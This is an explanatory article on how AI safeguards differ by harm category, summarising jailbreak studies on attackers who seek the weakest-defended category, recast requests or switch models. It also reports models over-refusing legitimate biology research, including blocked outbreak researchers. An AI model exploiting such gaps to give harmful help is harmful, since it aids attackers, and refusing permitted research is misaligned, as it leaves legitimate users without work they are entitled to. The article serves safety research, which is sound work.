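# Uneven Safeguards in AI Models: How Attackers Seek the Weakest-Defended Harm Category and Recast Requests to Fit It

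## What does it mean to attack the weakest-defended category?

Some people ask AI chat models such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with something harmful, such as a scam or a weapon. Developers use technical measures called safeguards to stop the models from helping, but they put far more work into guarding against some kinds of harm than others. Someone who wants harmful help can therefore look for the weakest defence instead of trying to beat the strongest. They can pursue whichever harm the developer guarded against least, make a request about a well-guarded harm look like a different kind of request, or take the request to another company's model.

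### The layers of protection

Safeguards start with a written policy that divides harm into categories, each covering one class of harmful outcome. Developers use these categories to train the model, filter its traffic and test it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, has one set of prohibitions for every user and further requirements for high-risk uses, and a team at the company enforces them through detection and monitoring. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity among the areas the policy addresses.

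Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. The developer collects example requests, trains the model to respond safely to them, and hopes that the habit carries over to similar requests. The list of harm categories guides what the examples cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its most capable model of that September, describes biology examples that were developed from specific threat scenarios and cover a broad range of dangerous agents and workflows. Cybersecurity had its own training environments, some modelled on real traffic. If nobody wrote scenarios for a harm, refusals in that area depend on what the model learned from the other examples.

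Safety classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and flag those that break a policy. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each checking for particular types of harm. When one flags a request, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Some classifiers cover a single topic, while others apply a policy that the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for sorting content in this second way. If the policy leaves a harm out, the classifier has no instruction to flag it. Developers sometimes disclose what their classifiers cover. When Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model, it published a list of the harms that its cybersecurity classifiers should prevent and of those that fall outside their purpose.

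Account monitoring tracks a customer's behaviour over time. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can warn a user or close the account. It also summarises conversations, because some misuse, such as an influence operation, looks innocent one message at a time. OpenAI can make its model refuse more requests from a suspicious account. The account thresholds in OpenAI's system card cover two areas, biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity, so which harm categories are listed also matters for account monitoring.

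OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. This is a sensible precaution for harms on the list, but it helps much less with a harm missing from the list, because every layer then has the same gap.

### The harm and the way of asking for it

Harmful requests differ in the outcome the person wants, which is the harm category, and in how the person presents the request, which researchers call the attack mechanism. The two are easy to confuse, and the example of a shop's returns desk helps to keep them apart.

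Suppose a shop lost a lot of money last year on fraudulent television returns. The manager wrote a strict procedure for them. Nobody worried about kettles, and nobody thought about warranty claims at all. A dishonest customer who walks in today faces these checks:

| What the customer wants money for | Presented as a return | Presented as a warranty claim |
|---|---|---|
| A television | Receipt, serial number and manager's signature | Receipt only |
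| A kettle | A glance at the box | A glance at the box |

The rows stand for harm categories and the columns for attack mechanisms. The top left cell, television returns, is strong because the manager wrote the procedure with a particular fraud in mind. The next cell, television warranty claims, is weak because the procedure didn't cover them, though no one intended them to be easy. An inspector who tested only television returns would overestimate the defenses.

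A chat model has a much larger grid. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats harms and attacks as independent dimensions, and its eleven harm categories and twelve attacks already make 132 cells for one model. Training examples and classifier policies cover some of these cells well and others poorly or not at all. A good score in one cell is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two share a harm category or an attack.

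### What the attacker can do

Target substitution means switching from a well-defended harmful aim to a different, less-defended one. In the grid, this is a move down a column. The attacker may not need any trickery. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, notes that systems answered some malicious requests directly. The relevant measure is the baseline unsafe-response rate, which is the share of plainly stated harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer.

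Reframing keeps the harmful aim but presents the request as belonging to a different, less guarded category, much as a customer who still wants money for a television might fill in a warranty form instead. It is one type of jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. Many other jailbreaks keep the request's apparent subject and change something else, such as its format.

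An attacker can also switch to another model. Each model has its own strong and weak safeguards, and the differences between models can be large. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

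Each option has drawbacks. Substitution only suits an attacker who will accept a different outcome, which may be worth less to them. A reframed request may get an answer that fits the new framing but is useless for the original purpose. The poorly guarded model may also be less capable. Whether a gap in protection matters in practice depends on these drawbacks as much as on the size of the gap.

### Where the idea comes from

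The standard explanation of why safety training leaves gaps comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways the training fails.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. An attacker can write a request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two aims. To test this, the researchers took an attack that imposed a condition on the form of the answer. It got on-topic answers from GPT-4 on 7 of their 32 main test requests (22%). When they changed the condition to one that no longer made refusal awkward, it got 2 (6%). A similar attack fell from 8 (25%) to none when they inverted its instructions. These counts are small, but both drops are consistent with the theory.

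The other failure is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the text a model first learns from, so the model can understand and act on some inputs that resemble nothing it has learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers to only 3%, but it appeared safer because it was less capable. Its responses were unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem and might make it worse, since safety training must also cover every new ability. They argued for "safety-capability parity",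 meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Their results also include a clear case of uneven protection. The role-play attack that worked best against GPT-4 succeeded on 75% of requests there but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. Yet an attack that combined several other mechanisms succeeded against Claude on 84% of the same requests.

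Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect, as they acknowledged. Their main results compare attack mechanisms, not harm categories. Separate evidence would be needed to show that mismatched generalization also occurs across categories, for example that training heavy in weapons examples fails to cover fraud.

The two explanations from 2023 still hold, but the numbers are out of date. All three models date from early 2023 and are obsolete, and developers have trained against attacks of this kind ever since. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers built those prompts to break older models.

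### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that receive an unsafe answer. This definition leaves open how to count repeated tries at the same request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe the common version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Each of n requests gets up to K tries and counts as a success if any of its answers is unsafe, and the rate is the number of successes divided by n.

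If every try has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, one try succeeds 1% of the time, ten tries about 10% and ninety tries about 60%, even though the attack itself hasn't improved. The formula is only a guide, because a real attacker who learns from each refusal may do better and some requests are harder than others. But it shows that "a 60% attack success rate" and "a 1% attack success rate" can describe the same attack on the same model, depending on how many tries are counted. Wei and colleagues' most quoted figure, success on all 32 main requests for each model, also combines several attempts. A request counted as a success if any of 28 attacks worked, whereas the best single attack reached 94% on GPT-4.

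Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small and old open model, and found that one that rewords the request beat one that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries doesn't fully explain the reversal. In another test, they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, another old model, a hundred times each in the original wording, without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, an automated judge scored at least one answer as unsafe. That figure may be too high, because the judge had a hundred chances per request to mistake a safe answer for an unsafe one. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

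An attack's measured success rate depends as much on how success is judged as on the number of tries. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language had a success rate of 96.0% when the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a second model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes on Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English.

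If one team gives itself a single try at fraud requests and another takes the best of twenty-five at weapons requests, their success rates cannot show which category has weaker protection. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on mismatches like this. One remedy is to publish the rate as a function of the number of tries. OpenAI does this for Astra in its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, where the model passes at n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

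A universal jailbreak is one that an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain, or across many domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies likens it to a recipe, as opposed to a one-off bad answer. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. An attacker with a universal jailbreak has to find only one trick, whereas without it they would spend most of their time finding a new one for each exchange.

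The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and OpenAI expects some to exist for any model of the current type. Testers therefore tend to report how much effort the search took. In FAR.AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, though this doesn't rule out jailbreaks that cost more to find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that drew cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol.

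## How much does protection differ from one category to another?

On most models that let some attacks through, the weakest-defended category is several times easier to break than the strongest. Cybercrime is near the weak end in most comparisons. Help with biological weapons was near the strong end until mid-2026, though the newest figures don't show this. Testers have measured the gap in hours of expert work, dollars, computing power and unsafe answers, and these different measures explain some of the disagreement between the results.

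### Biological weapons and other dangerous fields

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long a specialist takes to find a universal jailbreak for a category. Its December 2025 trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the older system's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes, because it still had a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the tester had to invent a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

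Other categories had seen much less progress. The testers broke the same model far faster for non-biological requests than for biological ones. Breaking a poorly defended category in a model on a company's own servers could take about as little time as breaking an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The direct answers mentioned earlier also show gaps within single categories. The hours of work therefore measure how long it takes to get answers to most requests in a category, and some requests may need no work at all. They also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker can copy it in minutes, as with the older system.

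*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared more fields and put a price on each. It used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In half of the requests, the harm lay in the technical information itself, and in the other half the bad intent was plain. The team combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 candidate attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker on its staff.

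Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them in stages. For a given model and domain, a candidate first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24. A candidate that passed both stages and worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak. The price of a model or domain is the average cost of finding one such jailbreak by random search.

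Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, about one in 16 candidates, at an average of $58 each. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 18, at an average of $278 each. The expert did much better, with 385 of the 500 hand-picked candidates working on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 candidates worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show which of their categories is weakest.

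Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in the cyber domain, at $24. A single domain can cost less than all five combined because the combined figure counts a jailbreak only once, even if it works in several domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report's definition requires it to work in only one, and most of the randomly built jailbreaks worked in just one.

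Biology was the exception to Grok's weakness. The expert had ten candidate universal jailbreaks for biology against the earlier Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert had about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave, describes a similar pattern for Gemini, which was robust on biology and much weaker on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives requests. Gleave attributed this partly to developers having started with biology.

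These weak spots don't seem to depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model by how often attacks succeeded. The random and expert attacks gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, though, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might expose other weak spots.

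The unevenness appeared only under attack. When the team sent its chemical and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them, so a tester who used only such requests would have concluded that these domains were well protected.

One reason to discount the biology result is that the automated judge that decided which answers counted as successes made more errors there. Checked against human labels, it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If an attack really worked on 95% of the requests in both domains, and the misses fell evenly, it would score about 64% in biology and fail the 75% test, but about 84% in cyber and pass. The misses can't be quite that even, since ten biological jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3. The 33% is also based on only about sixty successful answers. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors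 don't distort comparisons between models. The errors are more likely to distort comparisons between domains. Biology probably was better protected, since the UK institute reached the same conclusion with human attackers, but the difference may be smaller than FAR.AI's numbers suggest.

More recent results point slightly the other way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its November 2026 figures for three new models are:

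| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

All three models were a little easier to break on biology. The half-point gap for Gemini may well be noise. Attacks on Astra succeeded about twice as often for biology as for chemistry. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 34 tries on average for biology and 71 for chemistry.

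This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings. The models are newer, and developers' chemistry safeguards may have caught up since the summer. Gray Swan also counts each break separately, whereas FAR.AI and the UK institute looked for one jailbreak that works across most of a domain. A model can occasionally fail against individual attempts and still be very hard to break with a reusable jailbreak, so the two kinds of test could rank the domains differently even on the same model.

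### Harassment, misinformation and other common harms

The domains FAR.AI chose include biological weapons and cyberattacks, the two on which developers have spent the most effort. Evidence on more ordinary harms comes mainly from academic tests of open models, which are usually smaller and less well defended than the leading commercial ones.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing power an attack uses up before it works. They argue that a success rate within a fixed number of tries hides this effort. Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step inside a computer. A model with N parameters (the numbers it learns in training) that processes L tokens, or pieces of words, uses about

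2 × N × L operations

A model with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 trillion operations on 250 tokens. For each request, the researchers added up the operations used across all attempts, including those used by any model that rewrites the request and by the model that judges the answers. They averaged these totals over all requests and recorded the average at the point where the attack had succeeded on half of them. A higher figure means better protection.

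Researchers measured how much computing it took to jailbreak Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with extra safety training, in different harm categories. The attack picked at random from a set of well-known jailbreak templates, with up to ten tries per request. The requests came from HarmBench, a public test set of 200 requests in six categories. Succeeding on half of the harassment requests took about five times as much computing as succeeding on half of the cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, a second test set with ten categories, unqualified expert advice took the most computing, about three times as much as privacy, which took the least.

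A comparison with the same model before the extra training suggests how the gap arose. Overall, the training raised the computation needed to reach 50% from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, or about 16%, but this modest average improvement hides setbacks in some categories. Most of the benefit went to harassment, misinformation and a general "harmful" category. In cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more unsafe answers per unit of computing from the safety-trained model than from the original. (The paper reports that another category got worse, but identifies it as chemical and biological harms in the text and as misinformation in a chart caption.) Results on JailbreakBench also worsened for privacy, fraud, malware and government decision-making.

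Even the best-defended categories in the fivefold range offered little real deterrence, since one run of this attack on all 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics card. The range also comes from only one small model and one type of attack. The more useful finding is that safety training can raise average protection while leaving some categories no better defended.

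Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag make a broader comparison in *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026). To test whether safety training carries over to other languages, they turned the HarmBench requests into templates, translated them into 60 languages and filled them with varied details, then counted the unsafe answers from seven open models. The requests contain no added jailbreak, so the results are close to a baseline unsafe-response rate, although translation can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the simple average over the seven models and the figures for three of them.

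| HarmBench category | Average of seven models | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 10.6% | 11.6% | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Cybercrime | 9.7% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 6.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| Illegal activities | 4.7% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| General harm | 3.9% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Harassment | 2.2% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

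The average rate is about five times as high for misinformation as for harassment. Harassment was the best-protected category on all seven models, and cybercrime was again weak. These results agree with those of Ehghaghi and colleagues, but both teams used HarmBench, so the agreement could partly reflect how HarmBench's requests are worded. For instance, it has only 19 harassment requests, and they may be easy to recognise.

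Individual models differ a lot from the average. The two Apertus models come from the same developer, yet the smaller one is weakest on misinformation and the larger one on cybercrime. Gemma gives unsafe answers to misinformation requests about nine times as often as to chemical and biological ones. An attacker who knew only the average ranking would often misjudge which category a particular model is weakest on.

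Two of the other four models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, stayed at or below 1% in every category. GPT-OSS refused 32% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, but Qwen refused only 3.5%. Fairly even protection against plain requests therefore seems possible without constant refusals, at least on this test set.

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran the same seven models on 500 prompts from another public collection, WildGuard, in 44 languages. They sorted both collections with the same labels and found that the categories' rankings were not very stable between the two. On HarmBench, the label "harm and misuse", which includes misinformation and malicious code, had an average unsafe rate of 8.8%, compared with 4.7% for "crimes and illegal activities". On WildGuard the order was reversed, with 5.2% for harm and misuse and 11.2% for crimes. Violent crimes and sex-related crimes each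 averaged about 2% on HarmBench but were among the five smaller categories with the weakest protection on WildGuard. Explicit content averaged about 2% on both.

The models, labels and judge were the same, so the difference must come from the requests. HarmBench requests are usually one direct sentence, while WildGuard prompts are often long and already contain some adversarial framing. The WildGuard figures therefore reflect both the harm category and the way the request is phrased. "Crime" also covers many different requests, and a model may handle some much better than others.

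### Do the same categories come out weakest?

Only partly. The units can't be converted into one another, so the rankings are the only thing that can be compared across tests.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours (UK AI Security Institute) | A specialist's time to find one universal jailbreak | How quickly others can copy it | Non-biological requests | Biological misuse |
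| Dollars (Timm and colleagues) | Average cost of a random search with FAR.AI's tools | The cost of building the tools, and attackers who learn from refusals | Cyber, for Grok 4.5 | Biology, for Grok 4.5 |
| Computing power (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Operations used before half the requests break | Skill and working time | Cybercrime | Harassment |
| Unsafe-answer rate (Neuwinger and colleagues) | Share of translated requests that get an unsafe answer | How much effort an attacker would need after a refusal | Misinformation and cybercrime, or crimes in general | Harassment, or explicit content |
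| Break rate per attempt (Gray Swan) | Chance that one jailbreak attempt works | Whether the same attack works on other requests | Biological, slightly | Chemical |

FAR.AI describes its dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find with its own toolkit, not as a market price. An amateur without the toolkit couldn't spend $24 and expect a working cyber jailbreak. The figures are good for comparing models and domains, as the team recommends.

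Weak protection against cyber misuse is the most consistent result. Tests measured it in dollars for Grok, in computing power for Qwen and in unsafe answers across the open models, with few methods in common. However, the tests use the cyber label for different things, from simple malicious code to breaking into networks.

Strong protection against biology requests is more limited. It appears in the commercial models that the UK institute and FAR.AI tested before August 2026. In the open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, protection against chemical and biological requests ranked in the middle on average, and for Apertus-70B it was the second weakest of all categories. A plausible reason is that some companies run extra biology filters on their own servers, which a downloaded model doesn't include. If so, the stronger protection is specific to certain products and is weak evidence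 of how models in general treat the subject.

Some models are so poorly protected in every category that attackers gain little by looking for the weakest one. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

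Protection also tends to differ more between models than between categories on one model. The prices in FAR.AI's test ran from $58 to more than $14,000, a factor of at least 240. In the HarmBench results, the unsafe rate for cybercrime alone ranged from 0.4% on GPT-OSS to 24.9% on Apertus-70B, or about sixtyfold, while rates across categories on a single model mostly varied by three- to seventeenfold. In Gray Swan's public attack competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded on the hardest of 24 models and 11.4% on the easiest. By contrast, its chemical and biological rates for any one of the three new models differ by a factor of about two at most.

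Part of this comes from comparing extremes, since the spread tends to grow with the number of models tested. But it still suggests that an attacker would usually gain more by changing models than by changing aims, provided the less protected model is capable enough. That may well be the case, because the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

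## Why do some categories get less protection?

Much of the unevenness is deliberate. Developers put their strongest safeguards on the harms they think could kill the most people, and they say so openly. They also have reason to use looser filters in categories where strict ones would block many harmless users. Gaps in the training and testing examples probably contribute too, but this is much harder to prove.

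### Skewed examples

Models learn to refuse from examples, so a harm with few examples could easily end up with weak refusals. Developers rarely publish their training examples, so researchers have counted the requests in public test sets instead. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests from ten of these sets into 44 harm categories. They found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were also heavily overrepresented, while very few requests involved violations of personal privacy or crimes against animals.

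Xie and colleagues needed a new list because the ten sets divided up harm differently. Some had one broad category for "illegal activities" where others had several narrower ones, and only a few covered legal advice or political campaigning. The team merged the existing categories, broke up the vague ones and had GPT-4 sort every request into the new categories. When a request didn't fit any of them, four of the researchers read it and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes.

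The fine divisions matter because a model can score well on a broad category while doing badly on part of it. Suppose a test of "illegal activities" has fifty requests about fraud and two about cruelty to animals. A model that refuses every fraud request but helps with both animal requests still scores 96%. SORRY-Bench avoids this by including ten requests in each of its 44 categories. The older sets didn't have enough good requests to fill every category, so the team wrote many new ones, and only 26 of the final 440 are identical to earlier requests.

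Generating requests by machine doesn't remove the problem. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) used a language model to write harmful requests in twelve categories. They got about 3,000 in most categories but only 580 for bad financial, medical or legal advice.

It's less clear that skewed examples cause weak protection. Computer intrusion and fraud were among the best-covered topics in the old test sets, yet cybercrime was weakly protected in most of the previous section's comparisons. Self-harm was among the worst covered, yet Ren and colleagues found that models were more cautious about it than about almost anything else. Test sets aren't training sets, and companies may well have plenty of private examples about self-harm. But the public counts are a poor guide to which categories a model protects. They are better evidence that a weakness in a rarely tested category can go unnoticed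 for a long time.

Some categories get less protection because developers chose to allow those requests, not because training data was missing. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, all now obsolete, on 440 requests. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused every request, so technical difficulty explains few of the gaps. Most models gave legal advice freely, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every time. Earlier GPT models mostly refused to give advice on adult content. GPT-4o mostly gave it but still refused every request to write sexually explicit material. This matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but prohibited erotica.

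### The worst harms first

The evidence that developers rank harms by severity is much stronger, because they explain their priorities publicly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out rules for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 family "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards for that reason, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

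Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers aimed at cybersecurity and research biology. It explained that models this capable could help malicious people cause serious harm in ways that other sources, such as search engines, could not. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (2026) that the company considers biological misuse one of the "most serious risks".

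Governments have chosen much the same harms. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks in their most powerful models: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks, but self-harm and ordinary fraud aren't on the fixed list.

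California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they deal with "catastrophic risks". The definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
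- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule leaves out a lot of harm. If a model helped scammers take $1,000 each from two million people, the $2 billion in damage would be spread over two million incidents. The scammers would also be directing the model, so the part of the definition about acting without oversight probably wouldn't apply. A model that encouraged many separate suicides would fall outside the definition for similar reasons.

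Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks centred on catastrophic harm by the end of 2023, well before either the code or the law, so the unevenness did not start with these rules. The rules make the existing priorities harder to change, though, because they give companies more legal reasons to spend on safeguards against weapons than on safeguards against fraud.

Severity is a good explanation for the extra protection that the UK AI Security Institute found in biology. It doesn't explain why protection against cyber misuse, which is on all of these lists, was still weak in most tests. Some of those results came from Grok and small open models, whose developers may have had other priorities. But many legitimate cybersecurity users also ask for things that look like attacks, and a developer can't be strict with attackers without also being strict with these users.

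### Harmless requests that look harmful

Suppose a filter catches every harmful request but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would block 10 people a day in a category with 1,000 legitimate daily requests, each from a different person, and 10,000 in a category with a million. To block only 10 people a day in the larger category, the developer would need a filter with an error rate of 0.001%.

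Suppose each category also gets 10 harmful requests a day. In the small category, half of the 20 blocked requests are harmful. In the large one, only 10 out of 10,010 are, or about one in a thousand. The filter is equally accurate in both, but a block in the large category is nearly always a mistake.

Whether those mistakes are worth making depends on how bad the harm is. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request, C the cost of refusing a harmless one, and p the chance that a flagged request is harmful. Blocking flagged requests is worthwhile when

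p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the small category, refusing is worthwhile as long as a harmful answer is worse than a wrongful refusal. In the large category, a harmful answer has to be more than 1,000 times as bad. A developer can reasonably think that help with a biological weapon is that bad and help with a misleading advert isn't. Protection therefore depends on both the severity of the harm and the number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which explains a particular gap.

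A better filter would help only up to a point, because the same answer to a dual-use request can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Making some vaccines involves growing a live virus, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. A filter that has access only to the text can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same request, so it will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker.

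Users have felt this most in biology. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's safeguards stopped it from answering almost any biology question and passed the question to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Anthropic knew that this would catch many harmless questions and accepted it, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that its classifier applies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules reduced biology handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, so by Anthropic's later standard about that share of the original handovers was unnecessary. Most of the benefit went to everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

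In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius that Stobbe described in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (2026). The Next Web doesn't give the number of researchers, their questions or the length of the delay, so it's unclear how much the block hurt the response. Blocking outbreak researchers is still a bad mistake for a biosecurity safeguard, since they are among the people it should protect.

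The problem continued after the August update. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes a test from September. A molecular biologist asked six models to research a method for breaking open human cells in patient samples, which makes it easier to find an infection's DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and the four open-weight models all answered. The biologist scored the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's 75%. This was one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers, but it's a good example of a safeguard that hinders a legitimate user without keeping the information from anyone else.

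Larger tests give conflicting results on how common such refusals are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions written by biology experts, 144 of them harmless. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless questions, and the worst answered 75%. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found much higher refusal rates when models carried out research tasks. The models refused between 7% and 74% of 61 routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of 46 tasks that experts had written to resemble threats. LatchBio concluded that models refuse legitimate research more often than they refuse the made-up threats.

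These results can be reconciled. SecureBio found that the wrongly refused questions were mostly on topics closely related to dangerous knowledge, and working virologists and microbiologists deal with such topics much of the time. A model could therefore answer nearly every question from a biology student and still be useless to a virologist. Refusal rates also vary greatly between models. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since every model received the same prompts, differences this large must come mostly from the developers' choices.

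DUAL-Bench provides the most direct evidence of differences between categories. Ren and colleagues showed 18 models images of written requests and asked them only to describe the images. Some of the requests were harmful, and others were harmless copies in which, for example, a cake replaced a bomb. Describing a harmful request is much less dangerous than carrying it out, so the researchers treated a flat refusal as excessive caution.

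All but one model refused 2% or less of the harmless pictures. The exception refused 13%, mostly because it mixed up which instruction to follow. When the picture contained harmful text, the refusal rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 70% for GPT-4.1. Child sexual exploitation and self-harm triggered the most refusals in nearly every family of models. Weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes came next, and several families refused noticeably less often for privacy and intellectual property. In the GPT-5 family, the rate was 25% for self-harm, 7% for child sexual exploitation and about zero for privacy and intellectual property.

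The 25% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Ren and colleagues counted as refusals some replies that described the picture and added a safety warning, which they consider the ideal response. The GPT-5 family's overall refusal rate averaged 9.5%, but these replies made up 7.9 percentage points of that, leaving less than 2% as real over-refusal. Almost all of GPT-4.1's refusals were outright. The category ranking is therefore decent evidence of which subjects make models cautious, but weaker evidence of where they refuse without good reason.

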